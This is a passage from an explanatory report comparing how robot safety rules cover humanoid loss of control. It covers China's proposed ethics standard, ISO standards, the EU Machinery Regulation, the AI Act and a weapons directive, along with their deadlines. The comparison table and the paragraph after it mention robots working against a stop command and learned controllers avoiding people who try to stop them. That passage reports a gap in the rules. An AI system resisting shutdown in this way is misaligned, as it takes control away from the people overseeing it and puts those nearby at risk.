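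The proposal also includes a one-touch switch, which Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* calls a kill switch. It turns off the robot's emotional mode but leaves the motors running. A resident could use it to end an unwanted conversation, but not to stop a movement that might injure her.

China's standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots is still only a plan. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting should take 18 months and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part. The public had one week to comment on this plan and eight related ones, including one for a mechanical safety standard, according to IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The mechanical safety standard will probably matter more for loss of control. Shanghai industry groups called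 for risk warnings and emergency response systems in 2024, but only as guidelines, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Laws of Robotics* (2024).

### Which forms of loss of control do the rules cover?

| | Link fails | Part or program fails | Learned controller errs | Wrong person commands, or robot works against a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Yes | Yes, in most detail | Only through limits on speed, force and distance | Partly, through security rules and the emergency stop |
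| ISO 13482 | Partly | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Partly, mainly through the emergency stop |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with outside assessment of learned safety functions | Yes, through protection against corruption and the emergency stop |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only if a person can still intervene | Only if a person can still intervene | Yes, through human oversight | A stop button, but no check on who gives orders |
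| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for enemy interference |
| China's proposed ethics standard | No | No | Only for emotional and intimate behaviour | No |

Only the Machinery Regulation and the weapons directive address all four forms, and both do so by stating aims. Neither includes a test for whether a learned controller would avoid people who want to stop it, or sets a maximum failure rate for the controller's decisions.

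Koetsier expects humanoids to start leaving their cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by April 2028. The Machinery Regulation will apply by then, but ISO's standard for robots that can fall over isn't due until around May 2028, and China's ethics standard until around June. The AI Act's duties for built-in AI start that August. The first makers to take them out will have no finished standard for the most obvious danger, an 80 kg machine falling on someone, when they try to convince customers and assessors that their robots are safe.
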